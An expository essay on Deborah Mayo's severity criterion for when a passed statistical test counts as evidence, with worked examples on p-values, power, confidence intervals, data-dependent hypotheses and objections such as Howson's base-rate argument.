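# How a Passed Test Counts as Evidence: Mayo's Severity Criterion and the Problem of Unspecified Alternatives

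## Hypotheses, tests and probabilities

Severe testing is an account of scientific evidence that the philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed since the early 1990s. Its central idea is that a passed test supports a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. It bears on the old question in the philosophy of science of when observations support a hypothesis, and on a long dispute among statisticians over what probabilities are for.

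A result can agree with a claim and still be no evidence for it, because the same result would have occurred had the claim been false. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, illustrates this with an exam. The claim is that a student can recite the capitals of all fifty US states. Suppose she passes by naming the capital of any one state. The pass agrees with the claim but gives little reason to believe it, because many people who know only a handful of capitals would also pass. Now suppose she passes by reciting anything at all aloud. Anyone who can recite fifty capitals can speak, so the claim logically implies the pass, yet the pass is even weaker evidence. If she must recite all fifty capitals to pass, a pass shows that the claim is true. The claim may be true in all three cases, but passing a worthless test adds nothing to whatever other grounds there are for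 believing it.

The same problem arises in research in less obvious forms. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, for which over 100 patients signed up. The trials relied on a model, built by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, that purported to predict which chemotherapy would work on which tumour. Researchers usually check such a model on data that its builders kept aside. A student warned that over half of the original samples had been dropped and that the check had included only those that fitted the model best. This selection made good agreement almost certain, whether or not the model could predict anything. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it, the predictions did no better than chance.

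### Where the account comes from

Mayo wrote a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of statistics at the University of Pennsylvania and joined Virginia Tech in 1979, where she is now professor emerita, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). In the preface to her 1996 book, she recalls that she might never have walked into a class on mathematical statistics if the statistics department had not been so close to the philosophy department. There she found the philosophers' problem of induction expressed in different terms.

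The word "severity" comes from Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn by trying to refute their conjectures, and that a conjecture gains credit by surviving tests it could have failed. Popper never applied the notion to statistical inference. Mayo set out her own version in a 1991 paper, "Novel Evidence and Severe Tests", and developed it at length in the 1996 book, which won the Lakatos Award in the philosophy of science in 1998. In the 2018 book, she applied the account to the disputes over statistical method that followed a run of failed replications in psychology and medicine. Mayo (2025), *Severe Testing*, an entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science*, summarizes the account.

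### Hypotheses and their denials

A hypothesis, H, is the statement whose support is in question, and not-H is its denial. In statistics H usually concerns a parameter, an unknown number that governs how the data arise, such as the proportion of white swans in a population. A simple hypothesis gives the parameter a single value (90 per cent of swans are white), while a composite hypothesis covers a range of values (more than half of swans are white).

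The denial of a hypothesis often covers many more possibilities than the specific alternative it is compared with. Mayo uses the swan example to show this in a journal article, *Severe Testing: Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025). A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black and fits the hypothesis that 90 per cent are white far better. But the denial of the 90 per cent hypothesis covers every other percentage, and one white swan does almost nothing to exclude those.

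Composite hypotheses also make probabilities harder to calculate. Suppose a teacher picks five states at random and passes a student who names all five capitals, with guessing ruled out. If the student knows all fifty capitals, the probability of a pass is 1. If she knows 49, it is 0.9; if she knows 40, it is 0.31; and if she knows 25, it is about 0.03. The claim "she knows all fifty" is false in each of the last three cases. So "the probability of a pass if the claim is false" has no single value until someone specifies which false case is meant, or how much weight each should get.

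The probability of a result x given a hypothesis H, written P(x | H), is different from the probability of the hypothesis given the result, written P(H | x). For example, the probability that a student speaks aloud, given that she can recite fifty capitals, is 1, but the probability that she can recite fifty capitals, given that she speaks aloud, is tiny. Those who prefer not to assign a probability to H write P(x; H) instead of P(x | H). When the result is fixed and the hypotheses vary, P(x | H) is called the likelihood of H, an unfortunate term because "likely" means "probable" in ordinary English. Several rival hypotheses can each have a likelihood of 1, because each fits the data perfectly, but they cannot each have a probability of 1.

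### Significance tests

In the 1920s the statistician R. A. Fisher offered Muriel Bristol-Roach a cup of tea, and she refused it because he had put the milk in first. Mayo imagines testing whether she could taste the difference with sixteen cups, with the order of milk and tea random, and supposes that she gets nine right. The hypothesis of interest is that her chance of a right answer is above 0.5. The null hypothesis, which represents no effect, is that she is guessing and the chance is exactly 0.5.

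A guesser gets nine or more cups right with probability 0.40. This is the p-value, the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed. Nine right is therefore poor evidence that the taster can tell the difference. Twelve right would be stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.04. (In the real tasting, Bristol-Roach got every cup right.) The words "at least" matter because any exact score is improbable when there are enough possible scores. Someone guessing at 1,000 cups has only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting exactly 500 right, but that score would not be evidence against guessing.

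Testers who want a yes-or-no rule fix a significance level in advance, typically 0.05, 0.025 or 0.01, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below that level. The rule can reject a true null hypothesis, which is a type I error, or fail to reject a false one, which is a type II error. A procedure's error probabilities are the rates at which it would lead to these errors in repeated use. Mayo uses the name "error statistics" both for the methods that rely on error probabilities and for the philosophy of evidence she builds on those methods.

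Error probabilities depend on the whole procedure, including parts that a report may leave out. Suppose a guesser takes the sixteen-cup test ten times and reports only her best score. The chance that at least one of the ten scores reaches twelve is about one in three. The figure of 0.04 assumes a single attempt, so it would be too low by a factor of about eight.

With larger samples, we don't have to count outcomes one by one, because the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Its spread is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of a single observation divided by the square root of the sample size. For someone guessing on 100 cups, it is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. A taster who gets 60 of the 100 right has an average of 0.60, two standard errors above the 0.50 expected from guessing. On a normal curve, the probability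 of landing at least one standard error above the centre is about 0.16; for 1.645 standard errors it is 0.05, for 1.96 it is 0.025, and for two it is 0.023. The example in Mayo's encyclopedia entry uses 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error is 1. An observed average of 2 then has a p-value of roughly 0.025 against the null hypothesis that the true average is 0.

The p-value describes how the data relate to a hypothetical explanation, here the null hypothesis. It does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which requires more than the test. The 0.40 in the tea example therefore does not mean that there is a 40 per cent chance Bristol-Roach was guessing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, includes this point among its six principles because researchers often want to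 read the p-value that way.

### Bayes' theorem

The extra ingredient is a prior probability, P(H), the probability given to the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem combines it with the evidence to yield the posterior probability:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / [P(x | H) P(H) + P(x | not-H) P(not-H)]

The numerator is the probability that H is true and x occurs, and the denominator is the probability that x occurs whether H is true or false.

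Suppose the teacher in the five-state quiz example knows from earlier years that one student in five can recite all fifty capitals, and that the others pass the quiz one time in ten on average. Out of 100 students, 20 know every capital and pass, and 8 of the other 80 pass as well. A pass therefore raises the probability that a student knows all fifty capitals from 0.2 to a posterior probability of 20/28, or 0.71. If half the students had known every capital to begin with, the same pass would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.91.

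Everyone who speaks aloud passes the worthless exam, so P(x | H) and P(x | not-H) are both 1, and the formula gives a posterior probability of 0.2, the same as the prior. So on the original problem, Bayesians and error statisticians agree that a result is no evidence if it would have occurred anyway.

The figure of one in ten, though, is an average over everyone who falls short, from the student who knows 49 capitals to the student who knows none, and the teacher can calculate it only by knowing how common each kind of student is. When not-H includes explanations that nobody has yet stated, which philosophers call the catchall, there are no records of how common each one is.

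### Two uses of probability

Bayes' theorem is undisputed because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but there is disagreement about which hypotheses have a prior probability to put into it. In the classroom example, the prior is a frequency, the share of students who know their capitals. No comparable share exists for a hypothesis about gravity or the effect of a drug. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, borrow the philosopher C. S. Peirce's remark that universes would have to be as plentiful as blackberries, so that we could pick them at random and see how often the hypothesis held. On the frequentist view, the parameter has a fixed value, and probability describes how often a procedure errs, whatever that value is.

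Bayesians use probability to express how credible a hypothesis is. Some take the prior to be a person's degree of belief, while others choose it by a formal rule meant to give it as little influence as possible. Either way, they can say directly how far to believe the claim now, which is what most people want to know from a test. But two people with different priors can read the same result differently, as the quiz figures of 0.71 and 0.91 show.

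The statistician Richard Royall devised an example in which someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of that result is 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so fit alone favors the trick deck by a factor of 52. Royall accepts this as a correct report of the evidence and says that a low prior should keep us from believing in the trick deck. Mayo objects that some trick deck would have been favored by the same factor whichever card had turned up. The method therefore doesn't test whether the deck is normal, because it would find against a normal deck every time.

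A Bayesian can reasonably reply that if we spread a small prior probability evenly over the 52 possible trick decks, the draw doesn't change the probability that the deck is a trick deck of some kind. This reply works because we can list all 52 trick decks and have an obvious way to divide the prior among them. The rivals to a scientific hypothesis are seldom so easy to list and assign priors to.

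The frequentist reading has a gap too. A low error rate over many uses of a procedure is useful to a factory inspecting bolts, but it is not obvious why it should matter to someone who wants to know about a single case. Mayo begins her answer with an example about weighing herself. Before a trip to Britain, she uses two scales at home and one at her doctor's office. The three readings nearly agree, and each rises by three pounds when she picks up three one-pound copies of her own book. After the trip, each scale shows a gain of four or five pounds. She concludes that she has gained about four pounds because scales that measured the books correctly would hardly all err in the same direction when measuring her unknown weight. Her reason is not that people who weigh themselves this way are seldom wrong in the long run.

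## Mayo's severity criterion

Mayo's weighing example already contains both parts of her criterion. The readings agree with a gain of about four pounds, and scales that had just weighed three books correctly would very probably have given other readings if she had not gained about that much. Stated generally, a result x is evidence for a claim H only to the extent that

1. x agrees with H, and
2. if H were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agrees less well with H than x does.

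Severity is the probability in the second condition. Mayo and Spanos write it with three terms, for the test, the result and the claim:

SEV(T, x, H) = P(T gives a result that agrees less well with H than x does; H is false)

The results that agree less well with H include weaker passes as well as failures. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50 and a student scores 90. Severity then depends on the probability that a student who doesn't know the material would score below 90, which is higher than the probability of a score below 50. Mayo therefore finds pass or fail too coarse for interpreting a particular result, although she recommends the pass-fail version as the one to keep in mind.

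Mayo leaves the measure of agreement in the first condition open so that people using other statistical methods can supply their own. She and Spanos require at least that x be more probable if H is true than if H is false.

Her simplest numerical example compares two exams, both meant to show whether a student knows at least 90 per cent of the material. The first fails 99 per cent of the students who know less than that, and the second fails only 40 per cent of them. If we know only that a student passed, the claim that the student knows the material has severity 0.99 on the first exam and 0.40 on the second. A pass on the second exam is poor evidence because 60 per cent of the students who don't know the material also pass.

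Severity is 0 when the test would always give a result this good even if H were false, as in the exam that anyone can pass by speaking aloud. It is 1 when the test would never give such a result if H were false, as in the exam that requires all fifty capitals. Mayo and Spanos point out that a trivially true claim passes every test with maximal severity but teaches nobody anything, so maximal severity is not enough to make a claim worth having.

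There is no fixed cut-off between the extremes, but in her encyclopedia entry Mayo treats a severity of 0.8 as poor evidence, because the test would give a result this good one time in five even if the claim were false. She does so even though a posterior probability of 0.8 might count as fairly good support.

Mayo and Spanos also distinguish a weak severity principle from a full one. The weak principle says that data are not good evidence for H if the test had little chance of exposing H's falsity. The full principle adds that data are good evidence for H to the extent that H has passed severely. One can accept the weak principle without the full one, as Mayo and Spanos suggest Fisher and Popper perhaps did.

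How severe a test is depends on which claim the result is supposed to support. Suppose a scan flags 99 per cent of patients who have a disease, but also 60 per cent of patients who don't. If the scan comes back clear, the claim "no disease" passes with severity 0.99, because the scan would have flagged 99 per cent of patients with the disease. If the scan flags the patient, the claim "disease" passes with severity of only 0.40, because the scan clears only 40 per cent of patients without the disease. A doctor who knew only that the scan was "99 per cent sensitive" could easily put too much trust in a positive result.

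### Calculating severity

Suppose the taster in the tea-tasting test gets 60 of 100 cups right, and the claim is that she does better than guessing, meaning her chance of a right answer is above 0.5. A guesser would get at least 60 right with probability of about 0.03 (0.028 by an exact count, 0.023 by the normal curve) and would do worse with probability of about 0.97. The second probability is the severity of the claim, and it equals one minus the p-value. A low p-value therefore guarantees high severity for the claim that there is some effect, provided that the p-value is right.

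That claim is modest, since a taster who is right 51 per cent of the time also satisfies it. To find out how large an effect the data support, we hold the result fixed and vary the claim. One of Mayo's examples concerns a body of water whose average temperature should be no higher than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A hundred measurements, with a standard error of 1 degree, average 152, which is 2 degrees above the limit. Take the claim that the true mean is more than 1 degree above the limit, and suppose that it is in fact exactly 1 degree above. The observed average then lies one standard error higher than the true mean, and 84 per cent of samples would have given a lower average. So this claim has severity 0.84. The same calculation for other claims gives:

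| Claim: the true mean exceeds the limit by more than | Observed average minus that value, in standard errors | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 degree | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 degrees | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 degrees | −1 | 0.16 |

The p-value, about 0.02, corresponds only to the first row. The third row is a useful benchmark because, in a test like this one, the claim that the true mean exceeds the observed average always has severity 0.5, and the claim that it exceeds any higher value has lower severity. The severity of the opposite of each claim is one minus the figure in the table, so the claim that the mean is no more than 3 degrees above the limit has severity 0.84.

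Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose criticism Mayo answers in her 2025 article, object that the figure 0.16 would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150. In their view, an account of severe testing should take some notice of what is normal. They are right that the figure would not change, but it still seems correct. If the water really averaged 153 degrees, 84 per cent of samples would average above 152, whatever anyone had expected beforehand. The comparison with the null hypothesis would change, because the sample average would lie about fifty standard errors above the normal temperature. Mayo would then suspect a faulty instrument before believing the result.

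Each row of the table is calculated at a single value, but the claim "more than 1 degree above the limit" is false at infinitely many values. As in the five-state quiz, averaging over the false cases would require a weight for each one, which a frequentist seldom has. Mayo instead requires severity to be high against every one of them, so only the lowest figure matters. If the true mean is exactly 1 degree above the limit, an average below 2 has probability 0.84. If it is half a degree above, the probability is 0.93, and if it is at the limit, 0.98. This probability rises as the true mean falls further below the claim's boundary, so the calculation at the boundary covers the whole range without prior probabilities. The shortcut works only because the rivals can be ordered along a line, which is not true of many rivals to scientific claims.

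### What a negative result supports

A result that is not statistically significant agrees with the null hypothesis, but the second condition shows when it is a mistake to conclude from this that there is no effect. Mayo discusses a randomized trial, published in 1971, of whether the contraceptive pill raises the risk of a blood-clotting disorder. At the end of the study, 9 of about 5,000 women on the pill had the disorder, as did 8 of about 5,000 in the other group. If the pill made no difference, an excess at least this large would occur about 40 per cent of the time.

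For a negative result, the calculation runs in the other direction. The claim is now that the effect is no larger than some value m, and a result that agrees less well with it is a larger difference than the one observed:

SEV(effect ≤ m) = P(a larger difference than the one observed; effect = m)

The claim that the pill causes no increase (m = 0) has a severity of only 0.40, because if the pill caused a very small increase, the trial would have given a difference this small or smaller about 60 per cent of the time.

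Claims with a larger m do better. The standard error of the difference is about 4 cases per 5,000 women. If the pill caused 5 extra cases per 5,000, the trial would have shown an excess of more than one case with probability 0.83. If it caused 9 extra cases, the probability would be 0.97. Mayo's rule of thumb, which is to add two standard errors to the observed difference, gives nearly the same bound. (With so few cases, the normal curve makes all of these figures approximate.)

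The trial supports only a loose upper bound on the harm, since nine extra cases per 5,000 would more than double the rate in the untreated group. A trial ten times as large, with the same rates in both groups, would lower the bound to between three and four extra cases per 5,000. Whether an increase of that size matters is a medical question that can't be resolved by calculating severity.

### Power and confidence levels

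Statisticians already have a measure of a test's ability to detect an effect. The power of a test against a given value is the probability that the result will be statistically significant if that value is the true one. Severity sounds similar, but power depends on a cut-off that the tester chooses before seeing the data, while severity depends on the result that actually occurred. Mayo (2011), in *Neyman’s Nursery (NN2)*, a post on her blog, sets the two side by side for a negative result:

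Power against m = P(a result above the cut-off; mean = m)

Severity of "the mean is below m" = P(a result above the one observed; mean = m)

Power and severity are equal when the result only just misses the cut-off, and severity is higher when the result falls well short of it. In the water example, with a cut-off 2 degrees above the limit, the power against a true mean of 1.5 degrees above the limit is only 0.31. But if the observed average were half a degree below the limit, the claim that the true mean is less than 1.5 degrees above it would pass with severity 0.98, so someone who looked only at the power would dismiss good evidence for that claim.

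When a result is significant, the higher the test's power against a given mean, the lower the severity for the claim that the true mean exceeds it. The power against a mean of 3 degrees above the limit is 0.84, because an average above 2 is very probable if the true mean is 3. For the same reason, an observed average of 2 is poor evidence that the mean exceeds 3, with severity 0.16. Mayo compares a smoke detector that rarely goes off unless the house is ablaze with one that goes off when someone burns toast. The second has more power to detect fires, but an alarm from the first is better evidence of a fire.

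*How not to turn power on its head* (2026), another post on Mayo's blog, describes the common mistake of supposing that a test gives poor evidence of effects it has low power to detect. In the water example, the test's power against a mean 1 degree above the limit is only 0.16, yet a barely significant result supports the claim that the mean is more than 1 degree above the limit with severity 0.84.

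The same confusion leads researchers to overrate significant results from very large samples. A taster who gets 70 of 100 cups right and one who gets 52 per cent of 10,000 cups right both score four standard errors above guessing. The claim that the taster's chance of a right answer exceeds 0.6 has severity 0.97 for the first taster and practically none for the second, since even someone with a true chance of 0.55 would almost certainly get more than 52 per cent right. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used a similar case to argue against significance tests. They assumed that, on the standard approach, rejecting a null hypothesis becomes more reasonable as the power of the test increases. Mayo replies that this is the reverse of how to read a significant result. She concedes that a simple reject-or-accept rule invites their reading, and she uses the severity calculation to prevent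 it.

Confidence levels are closer to severity. A confidence level is the proportion of the intervals calculated by a procedure that would include the true value. In the water example, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to about 4 degrees above the limit. The claim that the mean exceeds the lower end of that interval has severity 0.975. In a simple problem like this one, a statistician could get all the same numbers as severity gives by calculating intervals at many different confidence levels.

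Severity changes how to read a confidence interval. Mayo and Spanos complain that a single interval doesn't distinguish among the values inside it. Both 0.5 and 3.5 lie inside the interval from 0 to 4, but the claim that the mean exceeds 0.5 has severity 0.93, and the claim that it exceeds 3.5 has severity 0.07. They trust the lower end of the interval for the same kind of reason that Mayo trusts her scales. If the mean were no higher than that, this experiment would very probably have produced a lower average.

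### Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data

These calculations assume that the tester chose the hypothesis and the test plan without looking at the results. When the results influence the choice, severity can drop to zero. The standard illustration is the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a board and then draws a target around the holes. The bull's-eyes agree with the hypothesis that he is a good shot, but anyone who followed the same procedure would score them.

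Mayo's formal version uses a coin. Suppose four tosses give heads, tails, tails, heads. Someone then proposes that the chance of heads was 1 on the first and fourth tosses and 0 on the second and third. The data have probability 1 under this hypothesis and 1/16 if the coin is fair. Mayo calls such hypotheses "gellerized", apparently after Uri Geller, the performer who claimed to bend spoons with his mind.

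If we treat the hypothesis as fixed, it seems to have passed a fairly severe test, since a fair coin would have produced some other sequence 15 times out of 16. But after any other sequence, the same person would have proposed a different hypothesis to fit it. The procedure rejects the fair coin every time, even when the coin is fair, so its severity is zero. When the data help to choose the hypothesis, the second condition must also cover that choice. If the selected hypothesis is false, the procedure must have a high probability of not passing it.

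Medical researchers can do the same thing, though the absurdity is less obvious. When a drug trial finds no overall benefit, they look for a group of patients, by age, sex or medical history, who did better on the drug. If they try twenty independent groups and report any with a p-value of 0.05 or less, they will have something to report 64 per cent of the time even if the drug is worthless. Their claim to have found a real effect then has a severity of 0.36, not the 0.95 they would calculate from the single p-value.

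Mayo accepts that a hypothesis fitted to data can still pass a severe test. Investigators who search for the person whose DNA matches a sample, for example, use the data to arrive at their hypothesis about its source. That hypothesis can pass severely because a match would be very improbable if the person were not the source. How often the whole procedure would lead to a false conclusion matters more than whether the hypothesis or the data came first.

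A tester can also decide when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. Suppose the true mean is 0, and the tester keeps adding observations until the average lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 0 in either direction. With a sample size fixed in advance, the probability of such a "significant" result is 0.05. If the tester checks the data up to ten times at equal intervals, the probability is about 0.19, and with no limit on the number of observations it is 1. Statisticians use plans that allow early stopping, but they adjust the error probabilities for the extra looks.

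Many Bayesians think that no adjustment is needed. They accept the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence in the data about a hypothesis is in the likelihoods. These are the same whether the tester planned 100 observations from the start or stopped at 100 because the result looked good. Some critics add that error statisticians make the evidence depend on what the researcher privately intended. Mayo and Spanos answer that a stopping rule is part of how the data came about and changes how often the procedure errs, whatever the researcher intended. The two sides disagree about whether the evidence from an observed result depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and mathematics alone won't settle that.

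For those who side with Mayo, one obvious precaution is to preregister a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. But Rubin (2025) argues that when researchers depart from their plans, they raise the probability of a type I error, and so lower the severity, by unknown amounts. Rubin concludes that preregistration does not make severity easier to evaluate if departures are permitted. This seems too strong for changes unrelated to the results, such as replacing a broken instrument before anyone has seen the data, but it is a fair warning about changes that researchers make after first seeing their results.

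### Checking the test's assumptions

Severity figures also depend on a statistical model, which may be wrong. In the water example, the model assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution with a constant mean and spread, and that each reading is independent of the others. Suppose the readings are not independent because someone took them in pairs, so close together that the second reading in each pair repeated the first. The 100 readings then amount to only 50 separate measurements, so the standard error is 1.4 degrees instead of 1, and the severity of "above the limit" falls from 0.98 to 0.92. Mayo speaks only of an "indication" of severity until the tester has checked the assumptions, a step she calls auditing.

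Mayo and Spanos describe a simple check for this kind of problem, the runs test. The tester marks each reading plus if it lies above the average and minus if it lies below, then counts the runs, or unbroken stretches of the same sign. Independent readings produce a predictable number of runs, and repeated pairs would produce far fewer. The check uses the order of the readings, which has no effect on their average, so the tester can use the same data to check the model and test the hypothesis.

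These checks have the same limits as other tests. The runs test can detect a problem without showing whether the readings are dependent or their mean is drifting. A passed check rules out only the departures it would probably have detected. Mayo and Spanos therefore recommend several checks that rely on different assumptions, for much the same reason that Mayo used three scales. If the assumptions are false, the data may support neither a claim nor its denial.

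### Two technical objections

In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* (2001), Uchii argues that one result can pass two competing hypotheses severely. In the earlier example, 60 right answers out of 100 support "not guessing" with severity 0.97. To find how severely the same result tests "guessing", we need the probability of the result if the taster is not guessing, which depends on her success rate. Uchii suggests giving every possible rate other than 0.5 equal weight. Since these rates lie symmetrically around 0.5, he argues, the average probability of the result must be 0.03, the same as for a guesser, so "guessing" also passes with severity 0.97.

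He illustrates the symmetry with four alternatives to guessing: success rates of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. For a single cup, the average probability of a right answer is 0.5, the same as for a guesser. The symmetry does not hold for all other evidence, although he takes it to be easy to see that it does. Tasters with rates of 0 or 0.25 would practically never get 60 or more cups right out of 100, while those with rates of 0.75 or 1 practically always would. The average probability of that result is therefore about 0.5, compared with about 0.03 for a guesser.

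Mayo's rule requires high severity against each alternative separately, not on average, and the alternatives include a taster whose success rate is barely above 0.5. Such a taster would get more than 60 cups right only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. So on this result, the claim that the taster does no better than guessing has a severity of about 0.03, and the claim that the taster does better than guessing has a severity of about 0.97. If the model is right, the severities of two claims that divide the possible values at a single point always add up to 1.

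Uchii also gives a case in which even a frequentist could average over the alternatives. Someone picks one of five coins at random, with chances of heads of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. A significance test would reject the fair coin, with a p-value of about 0.03, and "not fair" would seem to pass with severity 0.97. Yet the fair coin is obviously the best candidate, since the coin with a 0.75 chance of heads gives 60 or fewer less than once in a thousand times. Exactly 60 heads are more than a hundred times as probable with the fair coin as with the other four on average. The result therefore doesn't agree with "not fair" in the sense that Mayo and Spanos require in their first condition, and the question of severity never arises.

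Uchii's remaining complaint is harder to dismiss. Mayo's 1996 definition refers to what would happen "if H is false", and she explains only fifteen pages later that she means each alternative taken separately. Uchii thinks she should have defined severity that way from the start, and that the tester must then know all the alternatives in advance. The tester can do this for a success rate, because every alternative is a number between 0 and 1. But nobody may be able to list every alternative to a claim about what caused an effect.

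The philosopher Clark Glymour raises a more recent objection, about what happens as samples grow, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, a preprint that the PhilSci-Archive seems to list as *Asymptotics for Severity* (2026). Part of the paper corrects a common description of severity as power recalculated with the observed result as the cut-off. Glymour is right that this describes only negative results. For a significant result, severity is one minus the recalculated power, so one rises as the other falls.

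Glymour's main argument is that more data need not bring severity closer to the truth. The power of a significance test against any fixed effect rises towards 1 as the sample grows, because the cut-off stays fixed while the results move further beyond it. Severity has no fixed cut-off. It depends on where the observed result falls among the results that would occur if the true mean were at the boundary of the claim. If the true mean is at that boundary, the observed result is equally likely to fall at any percentile, whatever the sample size, so severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A tester who demands a severity of 0.95 will then pass the claim 5 per cent of the time, however much data she collects. Glymour concludes that the tester must raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows, and adds that no single schedule for raising it works uniformly for all effects.

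The argument assumes that the true mean lies exactly at the boundary. Away from the boundary, severity does approach 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones as the sample grows. Suppose the true mean is 1, the observed average equals it, and single observations have a standard deviation of 10. The true claim "the mean exceeds 0.5" then has severity 0.69 with 100 observations, 0.84 with 400 and 0.99 with 2,500. The severity of the false claim "the mean exceeds 1.5" falls from 0.31 to 0.16 to less than 0.01 over the same sample sizes.

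Glymour's result holds at the boundary. If the mean is exactly 1, the claim that it exceeds 1 is false, and a tester who requires a severity of 0.95 will wrongly pass it one time in twenty. But she accepted that error rate when she chose the threshold. An ordinary significance test at the 0.05 level also rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty, whatever the sample size. As Glymour notes, a tester who wants that error to disappear has to lower the significance level as the sample grows.

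## The base-rate objection

A claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false when true claims of its kind are so rare that, even with a low rate of false passes, most claims that pass are false. In 1997 Colin Howson used examples of disease tests to argue that such cases refute Mayo's account. Mayo (1997) restates the argument with a college admissions test in *Response to Howson and Laudan*.

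In her version, 99.9 per cent of the students in a population are not ready for a competitive four-year college. Students who are ready always pass the test, and students who are not ready pass 5 per cent of the time. Someone picks a student, Mary, at random, and she passes.

The claim "Mary is ready" seems to meet both of Mayo's conditions. A pass agrees with the claim, and if the claim were false, Mary would have failed with probability 0.95, so its severity is 0.95. But out of 100,000 such students, the 100 who are ready all pass, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are not. Only 100 of the 5,095 students who pass are ready, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that Mary is not ready is about 0.98.

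Making the test more severe doesn't help if the claim is also true less often. In *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Spanos (2010) discusses figures from the philosopher Peter Achinstein for a disease that affects one person in ten million. The test detects 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 2 in every 100,000 healthy people. After a positive result, the claim "this person has the disease" has a severity of 0.99998 but a probability of 0.004.

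Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, breaks Howson's argument into four premises. Applied to Mary and to severity, they are:

1. Mayo's account tells us to use severity to decide whether Mary is ready.
2. If so, it tells us to believe that she is ready, because that claim has passed a severe test.
3. The probability that she is ready is only about 0.02.
4. A rule that tells us to believe something so improbable is unsound.

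Nobody disputes the arithmetic in the third premise, but the second premise treats good evidence for a claim as sufficient reason to believe it, and Bayesians usually distinguish the two. On their standard definition, evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Mary's pass raises the probability that she is ready from 0.001 to 0.02, a large increase. By Bayesian standards, Howson is therefore wrong to say that passing gives "no indication" that the claim is correct, though he is right that a pass leaves the claim improbable.

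### What error probabilities are for

Mayo replies that Howson faults error probabilities for not being posterior probabilities, which they were never meant to be. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed tests with controlled type I and type II error rates, wanted methods for hypotheses that have no known frequency of being true. Mayo (1997) points out in *Error Statistics and Learning from Error* that an error statistician can also use such a frequency when it exists.

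She adds that "Mary is ready" is not a statistical hypothesis, because it describes one member of a population rather than the process that generates the data. Spanos develops this point by arguing that in Achinstein's example we already know how common the disease is and how often the test errs, so there is nothing left to learn about the population. We deduce the figure of 0.004 from known probabilities rather than inferring an unknown parameter from data.

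Dethier agrees, and shows that Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks all treat these as different problems. Howson had anticipated the objection and answered that the example satisfies the conditions for a severe test, whatever kind of hypothesis it involves. Dethier replies that the results of applying a rule outside its intended range don't show that the rule is unsound, just as nobody faults formal logic for the results of applying it to strings of symbols that aren't proper formulas.

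This clears classical statistics of the charge of fallacy and undercuts the philosopher Jan Sprenger's claim that significance testing is "logically invalid", so far as that claim rests on base rates. It helps Mayo less, because she applies severity much more widely. Her own exam examples are about what a particular student knows, so she can't exclude Mary's case merely because it concerns one student. She needs to concede that when we know a relevant frequency, severity alone doesn't determine what we should believe.

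Mayo also argues that in realistic cases the improbable claim has not passed a severe test. Suppose an abnormal screening result is practically certain for a woman with breast cancer and has a probability of 0.01 for a woman with no breast disease. If 5 women in 10,000 have cancer and the rest have no breast disease, the probability of cancer after an abnormal result is about 5 per cent. But benign conditions can often produce abnormal results too, so the claim "she has cancer" has low severity, and only "she has some breast disease" passes a severe test.

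That point about screening is sound, but it doesn't answer Howson. A blog post, *Mayo's Reasons for Rejecting Premise 4 of Howson's Argument* (2011), notes that he can stipulate a case with no intermediate condition. Mary's example is already close to that, since every unready student has the same 5 per cent chance of passing. Mayo grants that the argument could be repeated with "some breast disease" as the claim, and then relies on the difference in aims.

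### The population and the student

Mayo objects to the prior probability as well. If Mary had come from a well-to-do suburb where half the students are ready, the same pass would make it 95 per cent probable that she is ready. Her performance is the same in both cases, and Mayo doesn't think the other students in her area should affect what it shows about her.

A Bayesian can accept part of this. In either place, Mary's pass is 20 times as probable if she is ready as if she isn't. The other students don't affect this ratio, but they do affect the probability that she is ready. If we know only that Mary was picked at random from the first population and passed, it would be a mistake to ignore that 98 per cent of such students are not ready.

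We usually know more about a person than which group they belong to, or can't tell whether the group's base rate applies to them. Dethier imagines Isaac, who lives in a town where crime, poverty and underfunded schools have left only one student in a thousand ready for college. He passes a test that gives the wrong result for 5 per cent of ready students and 5 per cent of unready ones. Nobody picked Isaac at random, and his circumstances may differ from his neighbours'. In the United States, where someone lives is also a good proxy for race, so relying on the town's rate could repeat past discrimination. A college might refuse to use that rate even if it predicted well, but its reason would then be fairness, not statistical irrelevance.

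Dethier doesn't think this example settles the dispute. Bayesians don't have to adopt the town's rate as their prior, although most would consider it relevant. Someone who sees statistics as a set of tools may prefer the classical tool for Isaac's case, while a committed Bayesian will say that a bad prior isn't a flaw in the theory. I expect that in practice some cases are fair draws from the population the base rate describes and others aren't, so it matters which kind a given case is.

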